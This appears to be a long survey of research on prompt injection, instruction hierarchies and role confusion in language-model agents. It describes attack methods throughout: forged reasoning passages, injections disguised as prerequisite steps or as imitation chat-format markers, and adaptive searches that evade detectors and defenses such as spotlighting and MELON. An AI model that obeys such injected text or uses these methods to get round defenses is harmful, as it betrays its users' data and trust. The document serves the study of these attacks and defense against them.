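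OpenAI tells the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and to follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction may be intended but could do serious harm, the model should ask the user. In other cases it should make its best guess and tell the user about the uncertainty. It should also consider which tool call produced the text, because sources with the same role tag can deserve different levels of trust. For example, an AGENTS.md file in the project's folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

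A text can also deserve less trust than its tag indicates. For example, a user might paste in an article without noticing that its last line contains an instruction to search the mailbox for Social Security numbers and forward them. That line then reaches the agent as part of a user message. OpenAI asks the model to identify where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as a quotation, and check with the user before doing anything that could have serious consequences. *Model Spec* describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully match it.

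Mislabeling may do more harm as models get better at following the ranking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that correct labeling is a security requirement, because training teaches a model to give more weight to any text with a privileged tag.

### How IH-Challenge trains a model

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a math tutor. The developer tells the model not to give away answers, the user asks for just the answer, and the model should offer a hint. OpenAI describes three ways that rewarding a model for getting such cases right can go wrong. The model may fail because the instructions are complicated, even though it understands the ranking. The grader may make mistakes, since it is often another language model. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing anything that looks suspicious.

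Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge, a reinforcement learning dataset, to avoid these problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. IH-Challenge's tasks are easy when nobody interferes. A higher-ranked message may require the model to include the word "kiwi", answer in a standard data format, or never reveal a PIN. Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and others require the model to extract information from a message and report it in a strict format.

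Each task has a short Python program that grades the response and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, which is the only place the attacker can write. The correct behavior depends entirely on the higher-ranked message, so the program's grade remains valid whatever the attacker writes. A language model is a less reliable judge. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system message asked for a lowercase label and a developer message asked for a capitalized one. The model correctly answered in lowercase, but the judge counted the attack as a success.

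During training, a second model writes the attacks:

1. The attacker, a model without safety guardrails, reads the task and proposes a message meant to make the defender break the higher-ranked rule.
2. A testing tool puts the message into the slot, runs the current version of the defender and reports whether its response passed.
3. The attacker revises the message and tries again until it stops or uses up its budget of tests.
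4. The defender answers the final message several times. The Python program grades each answer, and training moves the defender toward the answers that passed.

The attacker doesn't learn, but its messages get harder to resist because it revises them against a defender that keeps improving. Guo and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to preserve the model's other abilities.

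A model could protect a PIN perfectly by refusing every message that mentions one. One group of tasks therefore uses harmless requests and counts a refusal as a failure. For example, the system message forbids revealing a PIN, and the user asks for a made-up PIN for testing. The attacker rewords this request to sound forbidden, but the model should still help.

Guo and colleagues trained another version of the model without these tasks. Higher scores are better in every column:

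| Training tasks | Hierarchy robustness | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| Without the harmless requests | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

The second model looks more secure on both security measures and is considerably less useful.

### Results for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues applied the training to GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness here means the share of prompts on which the model obeys the higher-ranked instruction despite a conflicting one below it. Some of the benchmarks resemble the training tasks, but others are quite different and need a language model to grade them, so the improvement isn't confined to rules that a Python program can check. These are some of the individual scores:

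| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer message against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System message against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, which includes injections | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
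| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The last two rows show that the model answers science questions as well as before, but its everyday chat responses are slightly worse. The chat questions are meant to represent what people ask ChatGPT, so a loss of five points would affect many ordinary users, most of whom never encounter an attacker.

The best evidence of robustness comes from a test in which Guo and colleagues had 127 remote workers refine their attacks over many attempts. Those who succeeded against a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. The original model withstood the attacks on 63.8% of tasks and the trained model on 88.2%, even though the workers made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). When the trained model also checked its own responses for violations, the attackers' success rate fell from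 11.7% to 7.1%. All the tasks were of types found in IH-Challenge, so the experiment measures resistance to new attacks on familiar tasks and doesn't show how the model would do as an agent with access to a mailbox.

The internal injection test, which had the perfect score, is closer to that situation because its attacks try to make an agent do things like send malicious emails. The test is static, but the score suggests that the training carries over to tool output, since the sample tasks in the paper put the attack in a user message. The much smaller gain on CyberSecEval 2 is a reason to interpret the score cautiously.

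Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, which they kept fixed. On IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and kept rising during training. Having the model check its own responses slowed the increase. A defender is therefore still vulnerable to an attacker that can train against it for long enough, even on the kind of task the defender was trained on.

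Changes to the prompt helped little once the model had this training. Prompt sandwiching, one such change, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. On the trained model, such changes brought small gains in robustness with larger losses in capability, and some reduced both.

### Failures without an attacker

A model that follows the ranking should be able to resolve a simple conflict between formatting rules. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on such conflicts. The study combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory rules and gave each rule in a pair the higher rank in turn, for 1,200 test cases. Code checked which rule each response satisfied.

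With only one rule in the prompt, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the one in the system message only 9.6% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the model. Larger models weren't reliably better, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. Telling the model that it must always follow the system message's rule usually helped, but even the best result, for GPT-4o on short prompts, was 63.8%.

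The models seldom mentioned the contradiction, with rates ranging from 0.1% of responses for a small Qwen model to 20.3% for Llama 70B. All six also favored lowercase over capitals and more sentences over fewer, largely regardless of rank. A model whose defaults match the system message can appear to follow the ranking without using it, so Geng and colleagues tested each pair of rules with either one ranked higher.

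In the version of the paper that appeared in 2026, Geng and colleagues removed the roles and put both rules in a single user message. They attributed one rule to a source with more standing in ordinary life, such as a chief executive as opposed to an intern. The percentages show how often the higher-status rule won among responses that satisfied exactly one of the two:

| What separates the two rules | Qwen 7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini |
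|---|---|---|---|
| System message or user message | 14.4% | 23.6% | 47.5% |
| Chief executive or intern | 54.0% | 32.4% | 70.0% |
| Scientific journal or personal blog | 57.3% | 36.8% | 73.2% |
| Majority or minority of experts | 65.8% | 62.0% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues suggest that models absorb these social rankings from the huge amount of human writing they train on, and learn about system and user roles only later. If so, that would be bad for security, because the program controls the role tag but anyone can write an email that claims to come from the chief executive. But the experiment didn't test such emails or put a claim of status in direct conflict with a role tag.

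These results are strong evidence about models from 2024 but much weaker evidence about current ones. Before its extra training, GPT-5-Mini already scored 0.84 on OpenAI's tests of conflicts between system and user messages, but those tests are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. *Control Illusion* also covers only single exchanges and formatting rules, with no tool output. To try to fix the problem, Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, but the gains were inconsistent. They describe their setup as minimal, and the results of IH-Challenge suggest that more extensive training can do much better.

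### More levels than roles

Four roles may be too few for an agent that takes instructions from several files, tools and other agents. All tool output shares one rank, although a company's own database and an unknown web page deserve very different amounts of trust. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instruction its own privilege number, which the surrounding software writes into the prompt next to the instruction. The prompt starts with a general rule that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number.

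The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the coding half, the model must solve a short programming problem while following 12 style instructions, many of which contradict each other. For example, one may require indents of two spaces and another indents of four. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

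Strict scoring accounts for part of the difference. A coding task has about six winning style instructions, and the model passes only if it follows all of them and the code works. A model that followed each of the six 90% of the time, independently, would follow them all in only 53% of tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also varied the number of levels while holding the number of winning instructions fixed. Accuracy fell for every model they tested as the levels increased from 6 to 12, by 6.8 percentage points for a small Qwen model and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of conflicts also rose, from none to as many as 11, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added levels or the added conflicts caused the drop, though in an agent the two would probably increase together.

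Reasoning before answering helps a lot. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning turned off and 60.9% with it set to high. Training on more levels may also help, but little such training has been done. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a hierarchy of five levels and reports that no earlier published method had gone beyond three or four.

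The benchmark shows that models' use of an explicit ranking can be fragile. In a variant where a higher number means higher priority, Zhang and colleagues changed each privilege number by up to three without changing the order. The correct answers stayed the same, but GPT-5.4 switched between passing and failing on 16.4% of the coding tasks. The benchmark doesn't measure how well models respect role tags, because it contains no attacks and each conflict lies within a single message.

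## Whether models perceive where text came from

A model can resist an injection without using the role tag. Suppose the agent in the Project X errand doesn't follow the outsider's request to forward the private email. The model may have perceived that the request came from a tool result, which it has learned to treat as data. Or it may have recognized a familiar kind of attack, because many of its training examples showed strangers asking for private mail. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorization.

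A model that relies on the tool tag and a model that relies on memorized attacks can get the same score on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but they perform differently when the attack is new. The tag is the same whatever an email says, so a model that relies on it can ignore a request it has never seen before. Memorization protects a model only against requests that resemble its training examples. It also makes the agent less useful, since a model that treats every request to forward private mail as an attack will treat the user's own requests that way too.

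Ordinary tests can't tell the two apart because the hostile instruction always sits in the less trusted role, in both training and testing, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. (The same is true of IH-Challenge.) They therefore tried the same hostile sentence in each role. The system message set up an assistant, such as a financial adviser, and listed the requests it must refuse. The hostile sentence told the model to disregard those limits. It has no authority in the user message, but at the end of the system message it comes from the developer.

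GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% of the time when it was in the system message, so its behavior depended somewhat on the role. After fine-tuning on data modeled on OpenAI's original instruction hierarchy, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made it less sensitive to the role. This was a small test on an old model, and refusing is a defensible answer to a system message that contradicts itself. Still, a model that had learned to rank its sources should have treated the two cases differently.

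### Shortcuts that stand in for the tag

To find out what models learn instead, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each system message gave a task, such as classifying questions, and each user message could be read as either material for that task or a separate request. They trained the model to treat it as material. The training data contained no attacks, so the model couldn't do well on attacks by memorizing them.

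The trained model resisted 90% of the attacks in one test set but only 33% in two others. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. It had learned to obey certain kinds of task regardless of who gave them. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the two low scores to 96% and 72%.

That exposed position as a second shortcut. The improved model did well when the system message opened with the actual task. When a few bland sentences about being a helpful assistant came first, it often obeyed the attacker, and in one test its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did much less harm when they came after the task.

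The bland sentences might themselves have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also changed the distance alone. In one test they inserted empty tokens before the task, and in another they altered only the position IDs, the numbers that mark each token's place in the text. In both tests, the further the task appeared to be from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model was treating whatever came first as authoritative. Similarly, Meta SecAlign's developers found that their model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last.

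Both shortcuts arise when trusted text always comes first and always contains certain kinds of task. Position, task type and role tag then all predict the right answer, so nothing in the training favors the tag. A developer can add examples that break one shortcut, but the model may then find another. Wang and colleagues instead tried to strengthen the role signal by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position IDs between the system and user messages. This marks every token according to its role, as segment embeddings and ASIDE do. Resistance to attacks that try to extract the system message rose from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma 2 9B. Resistance to attacks that try to take over the task rose less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma.

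### Reading the perceived role from inside the model

Wang and colleagues worked from the models' answers, which leave an ambiguity. A model that obeys a tool result may have mistaken it for the user's words, or it may have perceived the role correctly and obeyed anyway. To separate these, Ye and colleagues looked at hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the role r of a token from its hidden state h:

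$$
P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}
$$

The probe has a set of weights w and a constant b for each role. It computes one weighted sum of the hidden state per role and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary text and made five copies of each, one in each role's tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, its final answer, and tool. Only the tags differ between the copies, so the probe can learn only how a tag affects the hidden states of the words inside it. Real conversations would make bad training data because text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user, so the probe could learn to detect the style rather than the tag.

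They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had written out its reasoning before each answer. With the correct tags, the reasoning scored 85% on average as the model's own reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the final answers. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The probe had been trained only on tags but was responding to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style in much the same way.

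That was one conversation and one model. For a broader test, Ye and colleagues took the user messages from 200 real conversations and placed them inside tool tags, as happens when an attacker writes a user-style command on a web page. These are the average scores for the user-style text:

| Model | Scored as user, in user tags | Scored as user, in tool tags | Scored as tool, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
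| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags have only a weak effect, lowering the user score by 3 to 12 points. If they determined which role the model perceives, the values in the third column would be close to zero. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model represents text as the role it sounds like, whatever its tag.

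Position is the misleading cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text, and the score declined steadily for text further in. A real system message placed 100 tokens in scored only 5%. This is the positional shortcut that Wang and colleagues described, measured inside a model that nobody had fine-tuned for the experiment.

### From confusion to compliance

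Misreading a role matters only if it changes what the model does. Ye and colleagues tested whether it does with an attack that adds forged reasoning, a passage that imitates how a model reasons before answering and concludes that the request is allowed. The model should examine the argument and reject it if it perceives the passage as outside text, but will tend to act on the conclusion if it mistakes the passage for its own reasoning.

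They tested forged reasoning on agents that had to summarize a web page and had access to a file of secrets. An ordinary injected command to upload the file succeeded 0% to 2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to between 56% and 70%. In a separate chat test with harmful requests, forgeries that gave absurd reasons for complying worked about as well as those that gave plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the models' compliance doesn't seem to have depended on the quality of the argument.

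The most informative test removed the forgeries' style. Another language model rewrote each forgery in normal prose, keeping the argument but dropping the phrasing typical of a model's reasoning. The success rate in the chat test fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the forged text's average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29%. Partial rewrites had smaller effects. Changing only the sentence structure lowered the success rate to 26%, and changing only the pronouns lowered it to 58%.

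Ordinary injections have no single style to remove, so for these Ye and colleagues wrote 212 frames to put around a fixed command. Some frames explicitly stated that the text came from the user, from a tool or from the assistant. They then ran 1,000 hijacking attempts on gpt-oss-20b, drawing frames and web pages at random with replacement, and measured how strongly the model registered the command itself as user text. The success rate was 2% in the group of attempts with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Ye and colleagues describe the groups only as quantiles and don't say how many there were, which matters because narrower groups would make the two ends look further apart.

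A similar analysis of 626 forged-reasoning attempts gives 9% and 90%. Half of those attempts are the rewritten forgeries, so the analysis partly repeats the style-removal result.

The probe seems to do more than pick out frames that claim to speak for the user and succeed more often for that reason. In a regression that controls for the claimed role, the user score has a coefficient of 6.01, so a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by about e^0.6, or 1.8. At the same score, claiming to be the user still multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Either the probe measures perceived role imperfectly, or the claim also raises the odds in some way that doesn't depend on perceived role.

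### Does the confusion cause the hijacking?

The researchers changed the style and the frames themselves, so their experiments show that these changes cause differences in both the internal score and the model's behavior. Whether the change in internal score causes the change in behavior is still open, because reasoning-like prose might make a model comply through some other mechanism and raise the probe's score as a side effect. Ruling that out would require changing the internal state directly while keeping the text the same.

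Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, did this on small open models. They started with prompts in which the same command was either something to carry out or part of a note to summarize. The difference between the average hidden states in the two cases, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d that points from "data" toward "instruction". They then took the hidden state h from one prompt and the state h_D from another, and replaced only the part along that direction:

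$$
h' = h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h_D - h)\big)
$$

If h has a value of −1 along d and h_D has a value of 3, the edited state has a value of 3 along d and is otherwise unchanged.

In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe could already distinguish instructions from data in layers where the edit had no effect. In layers 18 to 22, the edit changed which tool the model chose in 82% to 98% of cases, while replacing everything except that direction changed it in only 4% to 7%. This is weaker evidence for a causal role than it first appears, because both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, one about the weather and one about arithmetic. They differed in which tool they needed, not in who was asking, so the direction must carry more than role in those layers.

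Edits along the same direction also did almost nothing against real injections, leaving the attack success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks near its baseline of 34.6%. Edits along a different direction, computed from the agent's own hijacked and unhijacked runs, lowered the rate to 21.2%. Yu and colleagues caution that such edits show what a decision is sensitive to, but not how the model reaches that decision without them.

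A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always follows the user when system and user messages conflict. A probe predicted which message the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that saw only which rules were in conflict and how the prompts presented them. Three standard ways of fitting a probe all worked well but found quite different directions.

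Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make the model follow the system message by pushing its hidden states along various directions. Without this intervention, the model followed the system message 13.2% of the time on four test conflicts. Pushing along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised this only to 15.6%, while using an average of four probes, one per conflict, raised it to 53%. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether pushing along its direction will change the model's behavior.

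None of this refutes role confusion. Yu and colleagues defined role within a single message, by what the user had authorized rather than by tags, and their models had at most 9 billion parameters. No one has yet demonstrated the last step, which is to change the perceived role that Ye and colleagues' probes measure and see whether the attack succeeds or fails.

Independent evidence supports the link between the role a model perceives and whether an attack succeeds. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B and measured how much untrusted text resembled system text. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is guesswork. On Qwen, the role probe scored 0.82 for attacks that succeeded and 0.63 for attacks that failed. A detector trained to identify injections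 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones.

The second detector seems to respond to obvious attacks, which are also easy for a model to reject. Gupta and Tembey conclude that noticing an attack is different from being influenced by it, though they warn that successful attacks may also differ in wording or length. They cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly mentioned the risk and then failed to act defensively. Recognition may therefore be unreliable even for familiar attacks.

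### Larger models

Ye and colleagues probed models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. Probes require access to hidden states, which companies don't offer for their commercial models, so outsiders can only test those models by their behavior.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested models with attacks that make part of a tool result look like a new message from the user. The attacks combined user-style wording with imitations of the chat format's markers. Because a model might refuse a harmful request from anybody, they also measured how often it complied when the real user asked. On AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's task 47.8% of the time when it came from a tool result and 49.8% when it came from the user. The figures were 29.7% and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5, and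 22.0% and 34.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In these runs the attacker's text reached the model without the usual escaping of special characters, which helps the attacker. With AgentDojo's default formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With another common format and escaping, it worked on both.

Large commercial models also confuse roles, but not always because of style. Edelman and colleagues tested the cues separately by asking models whether a snippet had come from a tool. In one version, the snippet's content suggested the wrong role. In the other, the snippet was random web prose with imitation markers around it. Content hardly ever misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but markers often did, while GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content. The results depend somewhat on the question's wording, but they count against a general rule that style outweighs tags. Models appear to combine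 several cues, in proportions that vary by model.

The correct rule is simple. Find the last genuine boundary token and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with two layers can do this. However, judging by content or trusting anything that looks like a marker gives the same answers on ordinary conversations, so training has no reason to prefer the correct rule. They checked what happens when training removes one wrong rule by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B in two ways. The table shows how often each version named the right source:

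| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each version handled new examples of the trick it had trained on, but neither reliably handled the other trick. This is the best evidence that training against known attacks need not produce role perception, and it comes from a much more recent model than the one Wang and colleagues used. It doesn't show that training on both tricks at once would fail. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist all the attacks they tried, but doubt that adding more cases would guarantee a sound rule.

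They propose using the confusion as a warning sign. The program always has a record of each message's true role, so it can compare that with the role a probe reads from the model and raise an alarm when part of a tool result registers as something else. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they trained their probes on whole simulated conversations filled with random tokens rather than on single messages. On Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the new probes caught more than 99% of the successful attacks in the test set with no false alarms, and they clearly outperformed probes built by the earlier method.

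Asking the model who wrote a passage worked as well as the probes until the injected text told the model how to answer. Gemma's detection rate then fell from 100% to 0%, while the probes kept working. However, the probes can't catch an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone, and the test didn't include attacks optimized to evade them.

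## Adaptive attacks on defenses that rely on the model

Most of the success rates so far come from attackers who didn't know which defense they faced or had little chance to adjust to it. A determined attacker can keep rewording an injection until the model follows it. Researchers have tested spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, StruQ and Meta SecAlign against this kind of attack, and all four did far worse than they had against fixed attacks.

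### The standard of proof

Security researchers judge a defense by the strongest attacker who knows how it works. The principle goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to language models.

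Suppose a test has N cases. Let A be the set of all injections the attacker could write, and let sᵢ(a) be 1 if injection a succeeds in case i and 0 if it fails. The number that matters is

$$
\text{worst-case success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{a \in A}\, s_i(a)
$$

which is the share of cases where at least one injection works. A static test replaces A with a handful of fixed texts, and even a thorough adaptive test tries only a tiny part of A. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound. If a defense survives, all anyone has learned is that this particular attacker failed.

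Researchers learned this from image classifiers. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defenses meant to prevent this. Others regularly broke those defenses with variants of simple, known attacks. Training the model on attacks optimized against it as it trained did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

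Nasr and colleagues consider the testing of language model defenses worse than the testing of image defenses was a decade ago. Many papers reuse lists of old attack texts, and others run a general-purpose method such as GCG without adapting it to the defense. This is partly because text is harder to attack automatically. Software can change a pixel's brightness slightly and measure whether the classifier's output moves in the right direction, but it can't change a word slightly, and swapping one word for another can have large and unpredictable effects. As a result, the best attacks on image classifiers come from an algorithm that needs little compute, but in 2025 skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models.

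### What attackers can see and how they search

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input affects the output. Anyone can get this access to a model whose weights are public. An attacker with less access can only send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. With still less access, the attacker sees only the text the model produces. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant may not even see that text, though they can often practice on their own account.

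Nearly all adaptive attacks run the same loop. The attacker proposes some injections, scores how close each came to working, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write more. There are four main ways of doing this:

- Gradient methods, such as GCG, use the model's weights to choose tokens. They remain unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write injections and rewards it when they work. OpenAI trains its own automated attacker this way, partly because an attack on an agent may take many steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. The attacker also improves as the underlying models do.
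- Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, while a program maintains a varied pool of the best ones. The attacking model itself doesn't change.
- Human attackers read what the agent did, form a theory about why the attempt failed, and try something else.

### Eight defenses on two small models

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defense. They tested two agents, one running on Vicuna 7B and the other on Llama 3 8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent. In half of the cases, the attacker wanted the agent to do something harmful, such as make a payment, and in the other half to find private data and send it out.

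Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight defenses. Three of the defenses were detectors: a trained classifier, a language model prompted to detect injections, and a filter for improbable text. Four changed the input by adding a warning, putting delimiters around the data, repeating the user's request, or paraphrasing the outside text. The last fine-tuned the model on examples of attacks it had resisted.

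Before the attacks adapted, some of the defenses had looked good. Ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent, and fine-tuning reduced that to 12%. On the Llama agent the rate was only 9% with no defense at all. (The adaptive rates were higher than those on the undefended agents, but this doesn't mean the defenses made things worse, because the undefended agents faced only fixed injections.)

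Zhan and colleagues tailored each attack to the defense it had to bypass. To beat a detector, they searched for text that would both make the agent call the attacker's tool and make the detector judge the message harmless. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. GCG tends to produce gibberish, which a filter for improbable text catches easily, so against that filter they used a method that produces more readable text.

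This is a severe test of weak models, and few attackers have the weights of the agent they target. The study didn't measure how well the defended agents did their ordinary work, and it tested delimiters and the repeated request only on Vicuna.

### Twelve published defenses

In the larger study, from October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection, and two to stop users from talking a model into harmful answers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

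The tests on agents used 80 cases from AgentDojo's Slack, Travel and Workspace suites. The static attack was one of the benchmark's standard templates. The adaptive attack was a search that could try up to 800 injections per case and read the agent's output after each one. Each cell in the table lists the static attack's success rate first and the adaptive attack's second.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
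|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% | 4% → 99% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize their results for the two prompt-based defenses by saying that attack success rose from as low as 1% with static attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% matches the result for spotlighting added to Meta SecAlign, which already resisted most static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly helped even against the static attack.

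Many successful injections described the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, doesn't help against this because the agent is still trying to fulfill that request and has only been misled about how.

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of about 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. Meta SecAlign is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, so it can be compared fairly directly with the undefended Llama column. Training reduced the success rate of static attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%.

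StruQ's developers had already found it vulnerable to GCG, an attack that needs the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues instead trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, and it succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested. The goal was still to make the model print a fixed phrase. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ and similar defenses imitated a system message, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The attacker also learned that repeating the phrase many times made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score that could mislead researchers because it had nothing to do with the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

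The main exception in the table is GPT-5 Mini. The static attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in 75% of cases without spotlighting and 47% with it. Marking data may therefore still help a model that already resists injection fairly well. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini at a high rate, but they didn't test this. They also found that results vary widely between runs, so some of the 28-point difference could be due to chance.

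The search also defeated filters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, it got past three detectors at least 90% of the time. Its success rate against PIGuard was lower, at 71%, but with PIGuard in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

MELON, another defense, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls anyway, they probably came from an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Most attacks would therefore have succeeded even if the method had been kept secret.

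Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's test where they could. StruQ's 100% is for printing a phrase, while Meta SecAlign's 96% is for making tool calls, and the attackers also differed, so the four-point difference doesn't show that Meta SecAlign is better. Comparisons within the table are safer, since its results all use the same cases and kind of search.

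### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a model with one user task and one attacker's goal from AgentDojo, and some included a defense. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

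The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 44% with spotlighting and 29% without it, while on Grok 4 it was 3% with spotlighting and 11% without it. Participants varied widely in skill and could choose what to attack, and each defense was tested on only one pair of tasks. So although the contest is good evidence that people can beat these defenses, it is a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed.

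The search had also attacked 29 of the scenarios in the contest. It succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. That comparison favors the humans, because it sets the best result from hundreds of people against a single run of the software. A fairer reading is that the search was about as good as a strong individual. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

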